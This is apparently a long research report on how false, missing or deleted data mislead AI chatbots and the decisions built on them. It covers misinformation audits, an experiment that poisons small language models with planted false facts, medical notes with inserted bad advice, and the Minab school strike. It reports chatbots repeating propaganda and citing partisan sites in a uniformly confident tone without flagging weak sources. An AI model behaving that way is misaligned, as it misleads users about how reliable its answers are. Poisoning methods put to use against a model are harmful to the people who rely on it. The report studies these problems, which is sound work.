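NewsGuard's own figures also vary a good deal. In its *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), the chatbots failed to counter the Pravda network's claims 24% of the time, counting both false answers and failures to respond. The March figure on that basis would be 52%. According to Sadeghi, some of the chatbots had stopped citing the network's sites but still repeated Russian claims from other unreliable sources. For false claims in general, NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports a failure rate of 40% in June and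 25% in July. The rate was 35% in August. Euronews (2025) notes that the August audit used ten false claims, so one unusually hard claim could change the result by several points.

### When pages have been removed

A censor can create a data void by removing credible pages. Suppose eight local web pages report a chemical leak and two official ones deny it. An assistant that reads five of the ten at random will find, on average, four that report the leak. If the authorities have the eight local pages deleted, it will find only the two denials, which agree with each other. To get the same result by adding pages, the authorities would have to get their own ranked above all eight local pages in the search results.

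The assistant may then tell the user that there was no leak and cite two official pages. It would be more accurate to say only that it found no independent reports, because their absence proves little where the authorities delete them. The assistant may also fill the gap with information from its training, such as a claim that the factory has a good safety record. Unless it says where this came from, the user can't tell that the information is older than the leak.

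Blocking a page has the same effect if the assistant's search can't reach it. Either way, the assistant can't easily tell whether nobody wrote about a subject or someone suppressed what was written, as with the silent districts in the outbreak example.

Audits like NewsGuard's would miss the effect of deleted pages, because they start with a published false claim and check whether chatbots repeat it. To measure the effect of deletion, an auditor would need a record of what was online beforehand, and would have to ask chatbots the same questions before and after the pages disappeared.

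Fact-checkers can also fill a gap in the live sources, with credible pages. In a NewsGuard test before the US midterm elections in November 2026, Copilot, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews repeated a baseless accusation against James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas. UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors* reports that the same tools referred to fact-checks after the accusation had been widely debunked. Microsoft explained that reliable information had been scarce when NewsGuard first asked, but Copilot had still given an answer.

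A larger study by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others supports the same conclusion. Models rejected false narratives 93% of the time if at least one certified fact-checker had addressed them and 76% of the time if none had, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. Failures were therefore more than three times as common without a fact-check. Fact-checks may not explain all of that difference, because fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims, which other reporters also cover. However, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about false claims both before and after it had published articles on them.

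### Audits in the second half of 2026

Several organisations tested chatbots in the second half of 2026, and NewsGuard took part in two of the tests. It worked on one with the American broadcaster NPR, which reported it in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NewsGuard's analysts wrote about the other in a Politico article that Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes at length.

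Two more studies concerned the midterms. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covers research that Dewey Square Group carried out for Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit that studies democracy. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) covers a study by Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Its chief executive argues that AI developers evaluate their own models and need outside evaluation, a service her company provides.

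*AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a shopping test by the company Podqi. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that Full Fact, which is campaigning for AI companies to check live official sources, asked five chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks.

| Who ran it | Sample | Questions | Result |
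|---|---|---|---|
| NPR and NewsGuard, August | 6 chatbots, 180 answers | False claims spread by China, Iran and Russia | 7% failed to challenge the claim |
| NewsGuard, September | 7 chatbots, 168 answers | Candidates and issues that partisan sites had covered | 48% cited a partisan site posing as local news |
| Dewey Square Group for IFPG, October | 7 chatbots and AI search tools | Real voters' questions | 5.1% had a clear factual error |
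| Forum AI, November | 8 models | The midterm elections | Nearly 40% had at least one factual error |
| Podqi, November | 3 chatbots, about 151 brands | Where to buy a brand and whether it ships abroad | Risky sites in 4% (Gemini), 8% (ChatGPT) and 15% (Perplexity) of answers |
| Full Fact, July to September | 5 chatbots, 22 questions a day | British public facts | Usually right, with some outdated or inconsistent answers |

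The first result isn't directly comparable with the 34% of March 2025, although it looks much better. NPR counted a failure only if the answer didn't challenge the false claim at all, whereas NewsGuard also counted answers that repeated a claim with a caveat. About three-quarters of the time, the chatbots met the stricter standard of correctly debunking the claim.

NPR also put the questions to four search engines. In 18 of 120 searches, or 15%, the relevant links on the first page gave only false information, so a user would have done worse with a list of links than with a chatbot. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the ordinary links. Abu-Fadel reports that Google's summaries were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half the questions and failed on most of those. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many answers NPR marked as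 failures still gave useful context.

The two studies of election questions differ by a factor of almost eight. According to Infobae, the agency that reported Forum AI's figure didn't say how many questions Forum AI had asked or how it had scored the answers, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. Forum AI may have asked harder questions or judged the answers more strictly. Answer length could also matter, because a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. If each statement has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with two statements has about a 5% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 20 has about a 40% chance.

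An average over all questions can also hide errors on the questions that matter most to voters. In the IFPG study, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could make someone miss a deadline or required step. Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated on these questions one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had partly used a connection meant for software developers. IFPG replied that it had compared this connection with the ordinary website and got similar results.

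Many of these errors occur without manipulation. In Forum AI's study, a Gemini model gave 3 November as the last day to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the real deadline. DeepSeek, relying on stale data, told Full Fact on 15 September that Keir Starmer was still Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini gave the wrong number of migrants who had crossed the Channel in the first half of the year because it subtracted July's arrivals from a total that also included 1 August.

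NewsGuard's September test, by contrast, looked at partisan sites that deliberately imitate local newspapers. The share of answers citing these sites ranged from 29% for xAI's Grok to 71% for ChatGPT. The test measured citations rather than errors, and a partisan site can report a fact correctly. NewsGuard also chose subjects that the sites had covered, which made citations more likely than for random questions about the elections. Chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones, perhaps because the left-leaning sites publish much more.

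Governments other than Russia's also appear to be publishing material for chatbots to pick up. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes the website of a supposed American think tank, which published about a hundred reports in nine days, 73 of them in two days. A researcher at the Quincy Institute traced the site to an advertising firm that the Israeli government had paid through subcontractors. The column does not measure whether the reports changed any chatbot's answers.

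### Whether chatbots report the gap

A chatbot that found only weak sources could still be useful if it told the user so, but the audits suggest that chatbots rarely do. Only one of the 168 answers in NewsGuard's September test mentioned that a source was partisan. In Podqi's test, 57% of the answers that included a risky shop recommended it, 34% showed it without comment and only 9% warned the shopper. Smaller brands, which probably have fewer genuine pages, produced the most risky results. Full Fact's chief executive complained that the chatbots used the same confident tone whether an answer was right, out of date or about something that hadn't happened yet.

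Citations don't solve this problem, because the cited page may not support the answer. Abu-Fadel cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis that found that the pages shown beside Google's AI Overviews didn't support about 11% of the factual claims in the Overviews. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, but the story came from a video that imitated the magazine.

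NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots gave no substantive answer to 31% of its prompts in August 2024 and to none in August 2025, after developers had added web search, while false answers rose from 18% to 35%. Correct debunkings, which the headline doesn't mention, must also have risen, from 51% to 65%. In net terms, slightly more than half of the earlier non-answers became false answers and the rest became correct ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a false answer does compared with no answer.

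NewsGuard's monthly audits count a non-response as a failure, even if the chatbot says it lacks the context to judge. This is reasonable when good evidence against the claim is easy to find. But when no such evidence is available, it would give developers who want a better score a reason to make the chatbot guess. A fairer audit would include some questions that no available source can answer and count "I could find no reliable report" as correct for those.

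It is also unclear whether stronger models cope better with conflicting sources. In IFPG's study, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, but the chatbots' ranking changes from test to test. ChatGPT cited partisan sites more often than any other chatbot in NewsGuard's audit, yet made far fewer mistakes about voting than Claude or Copilot in IFPG's. Each chatbot also ran its own searches, so a good answer could have come from a better model or from better search results. To separate the two, researchers would have to give a weaker and a stronger model the same sets of conflicting pages, with the true account missing from some sets.

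## Whether false data change the decision and not only the answer

The chatbot audits counted bad answers, but a bad answer does harm only if someone acts on it. As in the outbreak example, a changed belief need not change the action. The action can also be wrong when the answer is right. A hospital might ask a language model whether a drug is safe in pregnancy and correctly learn that it isn't, yet the same model might include that drug in a treatment plan it drafts for a pregnant patient.

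Auditors usually check what a model has learned by asking it directly. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether the answers predict what the model does when a decision depends on the same fact. The answers often didn't, and Tian and Rizoiu call this difference the audit gap.

### A game with a fixed rule

In a game called Guess the Capital, each board has eight cards showing a country's true capital, a false capital and six other cities. The model doesn't see the board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the country's capital is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers, so the pick can change only if the answers change.

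Four of the seven questions have different answers for the true and false capitals. The false capital can win only if the model's answers favour it on at least three of those four, or on two if it wins a tie-break, so a single wrong answer can't change the result.

Before the game, Tian and Rizoiu trained two copies of each model further on short statements about capitals. One copy was trained on extra statements that were true, and the other on false ones such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The two sets of statements otherwise matched in number, order and wording. In the main runs with the two smallest models, each of 11 countries had 1,000 false statements and 465 true ones. Neither copy was trained on the game.

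The truthfully trained copy is needed because further training can damage a model even if every statement is true. In a separate experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 77.4% on MMLU, a broad exam of 14,042 questions. It scored 73.3% after training on true statements about a capital and 73.0% after training on false ones. Without the truthfully trained copy, one might have blamed the falsehoods for the whole 4.4-point loss, but they accounted for at most 0.3 points.

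The errors that the researchers had planted also did not show up in the exam results. After they trained a model on text that put the spleen on the wrong side of the body, it failed all 12 of their own questions about the spleen's position but got both of the exam's questions about it right.

### How eight models chose

The table shows the results for the main test. In the direct test, a model fails if it gives the false capital a higher probability than the true one.

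| Model (billions of parameters) | Direct test failed after false training | False card chosen after true training | False card chosen after false training | True card chosen after true training | True card chosen after false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 100.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
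| Llama 3.2 (3) | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 (9) | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 (9) | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear (48) | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

The models trained on false data failed the direct test 95.8 to 100% of the time, but in the game they chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the controls. Six of the eight models still picked the true card on more than three-quarters of the boards, whereas an auditor who saw only the direct test would have expected nearly every decision about these countries to be wrong.

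Tian and Rizoiu also tested the smallest model on steps between the direct test and the game. When it had to choose among all eight cities instead of two, it still preferred the false capital 94.5% of the time, so the number of options hardly mattered. The rate dropped sharply when the model had to judge whether the capital was in a group instead of naming it. On a single question that separated the two capitals, its answer favoured the false one on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27–29% for truthfully trained models. Combining seven answers lowered the figure to 21.3%.

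This suggests that the model had learned to complete a sentence more than it had learned a fact about the country. Another run, with more concentrated false training, supports this interpretation. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave the false capital in response to all 55 prompts that asked for one, but it rejected all of the 11 false statements when asked whether they were true.

Writing out steps often helps a model reason, but it can also lead the model to use a falsehood that it doesn't use when answering directly. When Tian and Rizoiu asked one model trained on false data for the currency of France's capital, it answered the euro. When they told it to name the capital first, it wrote London and then the pound sterling. Across 231 such questions, the answer matched the false city 63 times when the model named the capital first and once when it gave only the answer. Only four questions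 passed the researchers' strict checks, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

### Errors that don't look like the lie

Training on false data also reduced accuracy in all eight models, by 3.3 to 26.4 points. In seven of them, accuracy fell by more than choices of the false capital rose. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but its choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. The rest of its new errors were unrelated cities.

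Because of the game's design, a lie about Berlin can lead a model to choose, say, Madrid. If the model's answers favour Paris on two of the four separating questions and Berlin on the other two, the cards for Paris, Berlin and a third city tie as the best fit. One more wrong answer can then make the third city win. An investigator who looked only for decisions that matched the planted falsehood would miss this damage.

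In the smallest model, false training lowered accuracy only on questions whose correct answer differed between the true and false capitals. But when Tian and Rizoiu gave Gemma a smaller dose of false statements, its accuracy also fell on questions whose correct answer was the same for both capitals, from 89.3% to 70.2%, so the training had harmed its general ability to answer that kind of question.

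### Facts that passed the test

With 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000, the two smallest models still passed the direct test in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of the 18 for the next larger model. Between two truthfully trained copies, such switches averaged only 3 for the smallest model and 1.5 for the next larger one.

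This is because a model passes whenever it gives the true capital a higher probability than the false one, however small the difference. In the truthfully trained version of the smallest model, the true capital was about 100 million times as probable as the false one on the scale the researchers used. The falsely trained version also passed, but the true capital was only 1.2 times as probable.

Passing the test was also a poor guide to how much the decisions had changed. In the smallest model, false training caused extra switches to the false capital on 6.1% of boards for facts that passed and on 6.6% for facts that failed. The sample is small, so a real difference of several points in either direction is possible. The size of the lead didn't consistently predict which countries' decisions would change most either.

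### Correcting the facts

If a developer discovers a false source, leaving it out of later training may not undo its effect. When Tian and Rizoiu further trained models that had been taught false information, using text that no longer mentioned the affected countries, false answers rose from 121 to 146 of 165 prompts.

Training on the true statements restored the facts. In one experiment, false statements had replaced every true statement about 11 countries in the training text. After correction, a model with 1.5 billion parameters preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons, so it passed the audit. In the game, however, it picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models originally trained on true statements scored 88.4% after the same correction.

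Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restores the answer but not the decisions built on it. That wording is a little misleading, because the falsely trained models picked the right card on 81–94% of boards before correction. The correction itself made their decisions worse, and it did so only in models that had first learned the falsehoods.

The corrected models chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. But their yes-or-no answers had become almost unrelated to the truth. They favoured "true" for 50.1% of the questions where that was right and for 49.0% of those where it was wrong. The models had regained the ability to name the capital but lost the ability to answer this kind of question. The experiment doesn't show what change inside the models caused this.

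The collapse may not be typical. When the false statements appeared beside the true ones instead of replacing them, correction left game accuracy at 82.7%, down from 88.8%, and the corrected models sometimes did better than their controls and sometimes worse. The researchers had planned to test nine combinations of model and type of fact. Six failed at the start because the models couldn't play the game well enough, and in two others some truthfully trained controls failed later. The evidence for the collapse therefore comes from three runs of one small model.

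Putting the correct fact in the prompt worked better in a small pilot. One corrected model from the milder experiment chose the right card on 43 of 55 boards without help and on all 55 when the prompt stated the true capital. Adding an irrelevant fact instead made almost no difference.

### The bushfire posts

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people, and had charged only 24 over fires they allegedly lit deliberately.

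The researchers trained copies of a small Qwen model on the false posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text. The posts made up 1.76% of the training text. The researchers then asked each copy for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Most of these requests didn't mention arson.

| Training text | Answers that asserted arson arrests |
|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
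| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Only seven of the 15 answers gave the false figure of 183 arrests for arson. Others reported 13 or 133. An auditor who searched for 183 would have missed more than half of the answers that repeated the false story.

To test whether the number or the wording in the posts led the models to repeat the story, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied the two separately. When the passages described arrests for arson, the models repeated that claim in 8 of 12 answers if the number was 183 and in 7 of 12 if it was the correct 24, so correcting only the number would have left most of the error in place. When the passages described charges, the models never claimed there were arrests, even with the inflated number.

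In the last part of the bushfire study, the researchers asked the models how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, and compared each reply with thresholds of 50 and 100. An official might use these to decide whether to fund an arson unit. The true figure, 24, is below both, so a reply above either threshold would lead an official using that threshold to the wrong decision.

As training went on, the models repeated the posts' number, 183, less often: it fell from 22 of 48 replies to 3 of 48. But wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. Of the 22 early replies of 183, 15 changed to 133, which is also above both thresholds, so the decisions based on them stayed wrong.

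The false posts led to more wrong decisions, but they were not the only cause. Models trained on neutral text made 68 wrong decisions out of 96, often because they also answered 133, and models trained on the corrected posts still got half wrong (48). None of the models gave the true figure by the end of training.

The controlled conditions in these experiments differ from commercial training in several ways. The largest model has 48 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion at a time, and most of the models are much smaller. In the capital experiments with the two smallest models, false statements made up about 35% of the training text, a share that few real falsehoods could reach. The bushfire posts are one family of claims, and otherwise identical runs produced from 2 to 8 answers out of 12 that asserted arrests. The decisions also came from a fixed rule, whereas a doctor or an official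 might notice that the answers conflict. The audit gap appeared in all eight models, but its size in a large commercial system is unknown.

### False advice in hospital notes

False information can also reach a decision through the documents a model reads while it works. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested this in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. According to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an announcement from their institution, Mount Sinai, they gave language models real hospital discharge notes with one invented recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by doctors. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary advice.

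Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that the study covered 20 models and more than 3.4 million queries, though Mount Sinai's announcement mentions only nine leading models and over a million queries. With neutral prompts, the models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of the hospital notes and 8.9% of the Reddit material. The rate across all the material was about 32%, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026).

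GPT-4o did best among the models that gave usable answers, accepting 10.6% of false claims, while the worst accepted 63.6%. *Large language models and misinformation*, a *Lancet* comment reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, reports that models specially trained for medicine did consistently worse than general ones. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted no false claims, but only because it refused to answer in almost every case. A hospital therefore needs to know how often a model rejects sound advice, as well as how often it accepts false claims. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures may not describe the models hospitals use now.

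Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that for these models, how a claim is written matters more than whether it is correct. The gap between hospital notes and Reddit is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the two sources contained different claims. A model's training text probably contains many refutations of a popular myth, while an invented instruction about cold milk is new and sounds harmless.

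A better test is to change the wording around the same claim. The models accepted the claim more often when the prompt added that a senior clinician endorsed it, but acceptance fell by almost 20 points on average when the prompt added that many people supported it. Clinical authority therefore makes models more likely to accept a falsehood, but it may not explain the whole 37-point gap between the sources.

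The prompts raised the question of whether the claim was true, which a busy doctor asking for a summary of a discharge note may not do. The study also didn't measure effects on patients, as *The Lancet*'s comment points out. *When Helpfulness Backfires*, a 2025 preprint, found that models often produce medical misinformation on request even when they have the knowledge to recognise that the request is wrong. Its conclusion is similar to Tian and Rizoiu's, that tests of medical knowledge don't always show how a model will use that knowledge.

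### The strike on a school in Minab

An organisation can have a similar gap if one office holds the right fact and another makes the decision. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Iranian state media gave a higher toll.

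According to Bloomberg, Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI had contributed. The Pentagon had not released their report by mid-October, so the details come from officials and other sources who spoke to journalists.

The school had once stood inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It was walled off from the compound some time between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The school also had its own website. An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a *Los Angeles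 Times* investigation, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. The data were stale, and none of these accounts suggests that anyone had falsified them.

The AI was part of the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for the Pentagon. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and ranks possible targets with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Maven used the wrong classification of the site. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the published reporting doesn't establish that the AI decided to attack the school on its own. The head of US Central Command, which carried out the strike, has said that people kept the final authority over what to attack.

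Those people made several of the reported mistakes. Central Command staff relied heavily on Maven and apparently expected it to detect old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software failed. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports that three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had displayed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency". It is unclear whether anyone carried out an optional check of the intelligence behind the target.

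Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. The error did begin with people, who had failed to update the record, and the same outdated entry could have misled planners who had no AI. But this is compatible with the investigators' finding of over-reliance on AI, because software can work as designed while its users rely on it for a check it doesn't make.

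Speed may have made the error harder to catch. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and spending ten minutes checking each one would take about 167 hours. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that software could do part of the checking by comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending any conflicts to a person for review.

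## How human judgement compares when the data are compromised

Sending doubtful targets to a person for review leaves the software in charge of most cases. A more sweeping response to bad data is to leave the whole decision to people. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. An AI system's conclusions depend on its data.
2. Some of those data are false, and others are missing.
3. People have other evidence, or can notice that the data are compromised.
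4. So people should make the decision.

The argument depends on its third step, a claim about people that researchers can test. Even if that claim is true, the conclusion follows only if people also use their extra evidence well. A doctor who knows something that a formula leaves out can still predict less accurately than the formula if she gives that fact too much weight.

### The record with sound data

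*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparison of people's predictions with those of simple formulas back to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 prisoners on parole in Illinois. For each prisoner, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and number of earlier offences, pointed to success on parole. Three prison psychiatrists predicted success slightly better than the count did but predicted failure much worse, and they left many cases undecided.

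In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with a formula's. He scored one study for the experts, but it should have been counted as a draw. In all the others, the formula did at least as well as the experts. In one study, counsellors predicted students' first-year college grades after interviewing them and reading their test results and an eight-page questionnaire. An equation that used only an aptitude-test score and high-school grades predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

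Later research has supported Meehl. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, is a meta-analysis of 136 studies of medical diagnosis, job performance, reoffending and other outcomes. It found that formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. By Grove and Meehl's count, the formula did better in 64 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the two were roughly equal in 64. Results counted as roughly equal if the difference was smaller than about that between 50% and 60% correct. The eight studies in which experts did better had no obvious feature in common, so they don't identify a field in which experts have an advantage. The experts' training and experience made little difference.

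In most of the 136 studies, the experts had all the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more than they did. So extra evidence, which people have according to the third step, was not enough to make the experts more accurate than the formula.

The experts seem to be weak at combining facts. Kuncel (2013) describes a consistent finding that people are good at collecting information but worse at combining it. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, for example, a formula combined 30 ratings, many as impressionistic as a psychiatrist's view of a patient's character. It correctly predicted the outcome for 85% of the 139 patients who didn't improve, while psychiatrists did so for 49%.

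Bail hearings provided a larger test. American judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial partly by predicting what the defendants would do if released. Nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done, which is the selective labels problem again. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, addressed this by using differences in leniency between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict one releases 80 of a similar 100. An algorithm can choose the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail as well. The lenient judge released the other 80, so researchers can compare how they behaved with how the strict judge's 80 behaved.

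According to Technotrends' *Reducing Crime with AI*, which summarises the study, using the algorithm could have reduced the jail population by 40% without increasing crime. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges tend to treat irrelevant details as informative. But the comparison measures only how well judges predict, and a judge may also care about the seriousness of a charge or racial disparities.

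This research shows that people combine sound data less accurately than formulas do. None of it tested the formulas on deliberately falsified records, so it leaves open whether people would do better than formulas with such records.

### The broken leg

Meehl described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. The formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so the doctor should ignore it. Compromised data can create many cases like this. If a ministry has hidden a cholera epidemic, a nurse with a ward full of cholera patients shouldn't accept a model's estimate that there is no cholera.

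People also overrule formulas for reasons that, unlike a broken leg, don't affect the outcome. Suppose the formula predicts that the professor will go out on each of 1,000 evenings. On 10 of them he has a broken leg and stays at home. On the other 990 he goes out 90% of the time, so the formula is right 891 times. Someone who overrules it only on the 10 evenings with a broken leg is right 901 times. If that person also overrules it on 90 ordinary evenings because the professor looked tired or the weather was bad, and neither affects whether he goes out, the person is right only 829 times.

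Each real broken leg he spots adds one correct prediction, and each one he imagines removes 0.8 on average. He therefore improves accuracy only if he makes no more than 12 such mistakes for every 10 real cases he spots.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could overrule it. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same overall release rate, so that strictness or leniency alone wouldn't affect the result. When they overruled the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than if they had chosen cases at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, so some people do have useful knowledge that an algorithm lacks. A court would have to identify those judges before it could benefit from their knowledge.

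Compromised data make a formula wrong more often, so overruling it becomes more worthwhile. Suppose someone has corrupted the records in 200 of 1,000 cases, and the formula gets all of those wrong but 90% of the rest right, for a total of 720 correct decisions. A reviewer who overrules it in 100 of the corrupted cases and 90 of the sound ones raises the total to 748, even though almost half of his interventions are mistakes. If he overrules the same number of cases at random, the total falls to about 636. Whether people should take over therefore depends on how well they can tell which data are corrupt.

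### How well people spot false news

The largest body of evidence on this comes from experiments with news headlines. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 results from 67 publications, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated how accurate true and false news items seemed, usually without seeing any other evidence. On average, they rated true news 1.12 standard deviations higher than false news, a large difference. Among participants whose individual ratings were available, about 80% rated true news as more accurate overall, and 12% rated false news higher.

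People were also slightly too suspicious. They were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), without weighting the studies by size, the average rating was 0.36 for false news and 0.60 for true news. The average for true news was therefore 0.40 from the correct answer, compared with 0.36 for false news.

Excess doubt does more harm when most news is true. A reader who sees 95 true stories and 5 false ones, and misjudges 30% of each, will reject about 28 true stories and believe one or two false ones. A health official who treated clinics' reports with the same suspicion might ignore dozens of real warnings to avoid acting on one invented outbreak.

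People were even more suspicious of news that went against their politics, rating both true and false stories lower, but they were no better at telling which were false. An official who distrusts everything the opposition publishes may think he has spotted its lies, even though he has also rejected its accurate reports.

The experiments probably overstate how well people would cope with a new deception. Most used false stories that professional fact-checkers had already examined. In three American studies, researchers instead collected headlines as news outlets published them. Those participants were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, and they erred by believing too much. Asking people to rate accuracy may also make them more careful than they are when they read the news on their own.

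*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an earlier study in which participants judged 40 news stories. The participants' first impressions were right about 51.5% of the time, little better than chance. This doesn't contradict the meta-analysis, because results depend heavily on which stories the researchers choose. Almost anyone can tell false stories from true ones if the false ones are absurd and the true ones ordinary. A person's skill at spotting falsehoods therefore has to be measured on the kind of falsehood at issue, as does an AI system's reliability.

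An AI indicator was right about 75% of the time on the same 40 stories, but the researchers set that accuracy as part of the design, so it doesn't show how AI and people compare in general. A fairer test for a health agency would give people and a model the same falsified records, with some reports removed, and ask both to make a decision. Headline experiments are a poor substitute because false news tends to be more surprising, sensational and politically slanted than true news, and readers may notice this. A case count that an official has cut from 40 to 4 has no sensational or slanted wording to notice, and readers can't rate a report that has been deleted.

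It also isn't obvious whom to choose as a reviewer. The Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled?* describes a meta-analysis of 31 American studies in which older people, Democrats and people who scored higher on analytical thinking were better at telling true news from false. Education made no significant difference, so a degree is a poor guide to who will spot a fabrication.

### What people know that the system doesn't

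People's clearest advantage is that they can go and look. In the earlier outbreak example, after someone had planted false reports in half of the silent districts, a reported outbreak had only a 17% chance of being real. Suppose a nurse in a district with such a report has an 80% chance of seeing patients with the disease if there is an outbreak, and a 5% chance if there isn't. If she sees some, the probability of an outbreak rises to 77%. In a district that is silent because of censorship, seeing patients with the disease would raise the probability from 8% to 59%, and seeing none would lower it to 2%. Her observation recovers much of the information lost to tampering, because whoever controls the reports doesn't control what she sees.

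This supports the third step of the argument but not the conclusion that the nurse should decide. The probabilities above come from a formula that combines her observation with the official data, and Meehl's successors found that formulas usually do this better than people. The agency could ask nurses what they see and let a system weigh their answers, which works if someone has foreseen the kind of observation that will matter. If the nurse finds that the clinic named in the records burned down last year, the system may be unable to use this, and then she or someone else has to overrule it.

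A second advantage people have is that they may know who is lying. A resident may know that the mayor's brother owns the local newspaper, or that a clinic that closed in March still sends in weekly reports. The reports themselves may not show this. In the bridge example, someone who knew who owned the news sites could have said how far to trust their matching reports. But people can also mistake political hostility for such knowledge, as the headline experiments suggest. One way to test a person's distrust of a source is to ask which of its reports are false, and then check those reports.

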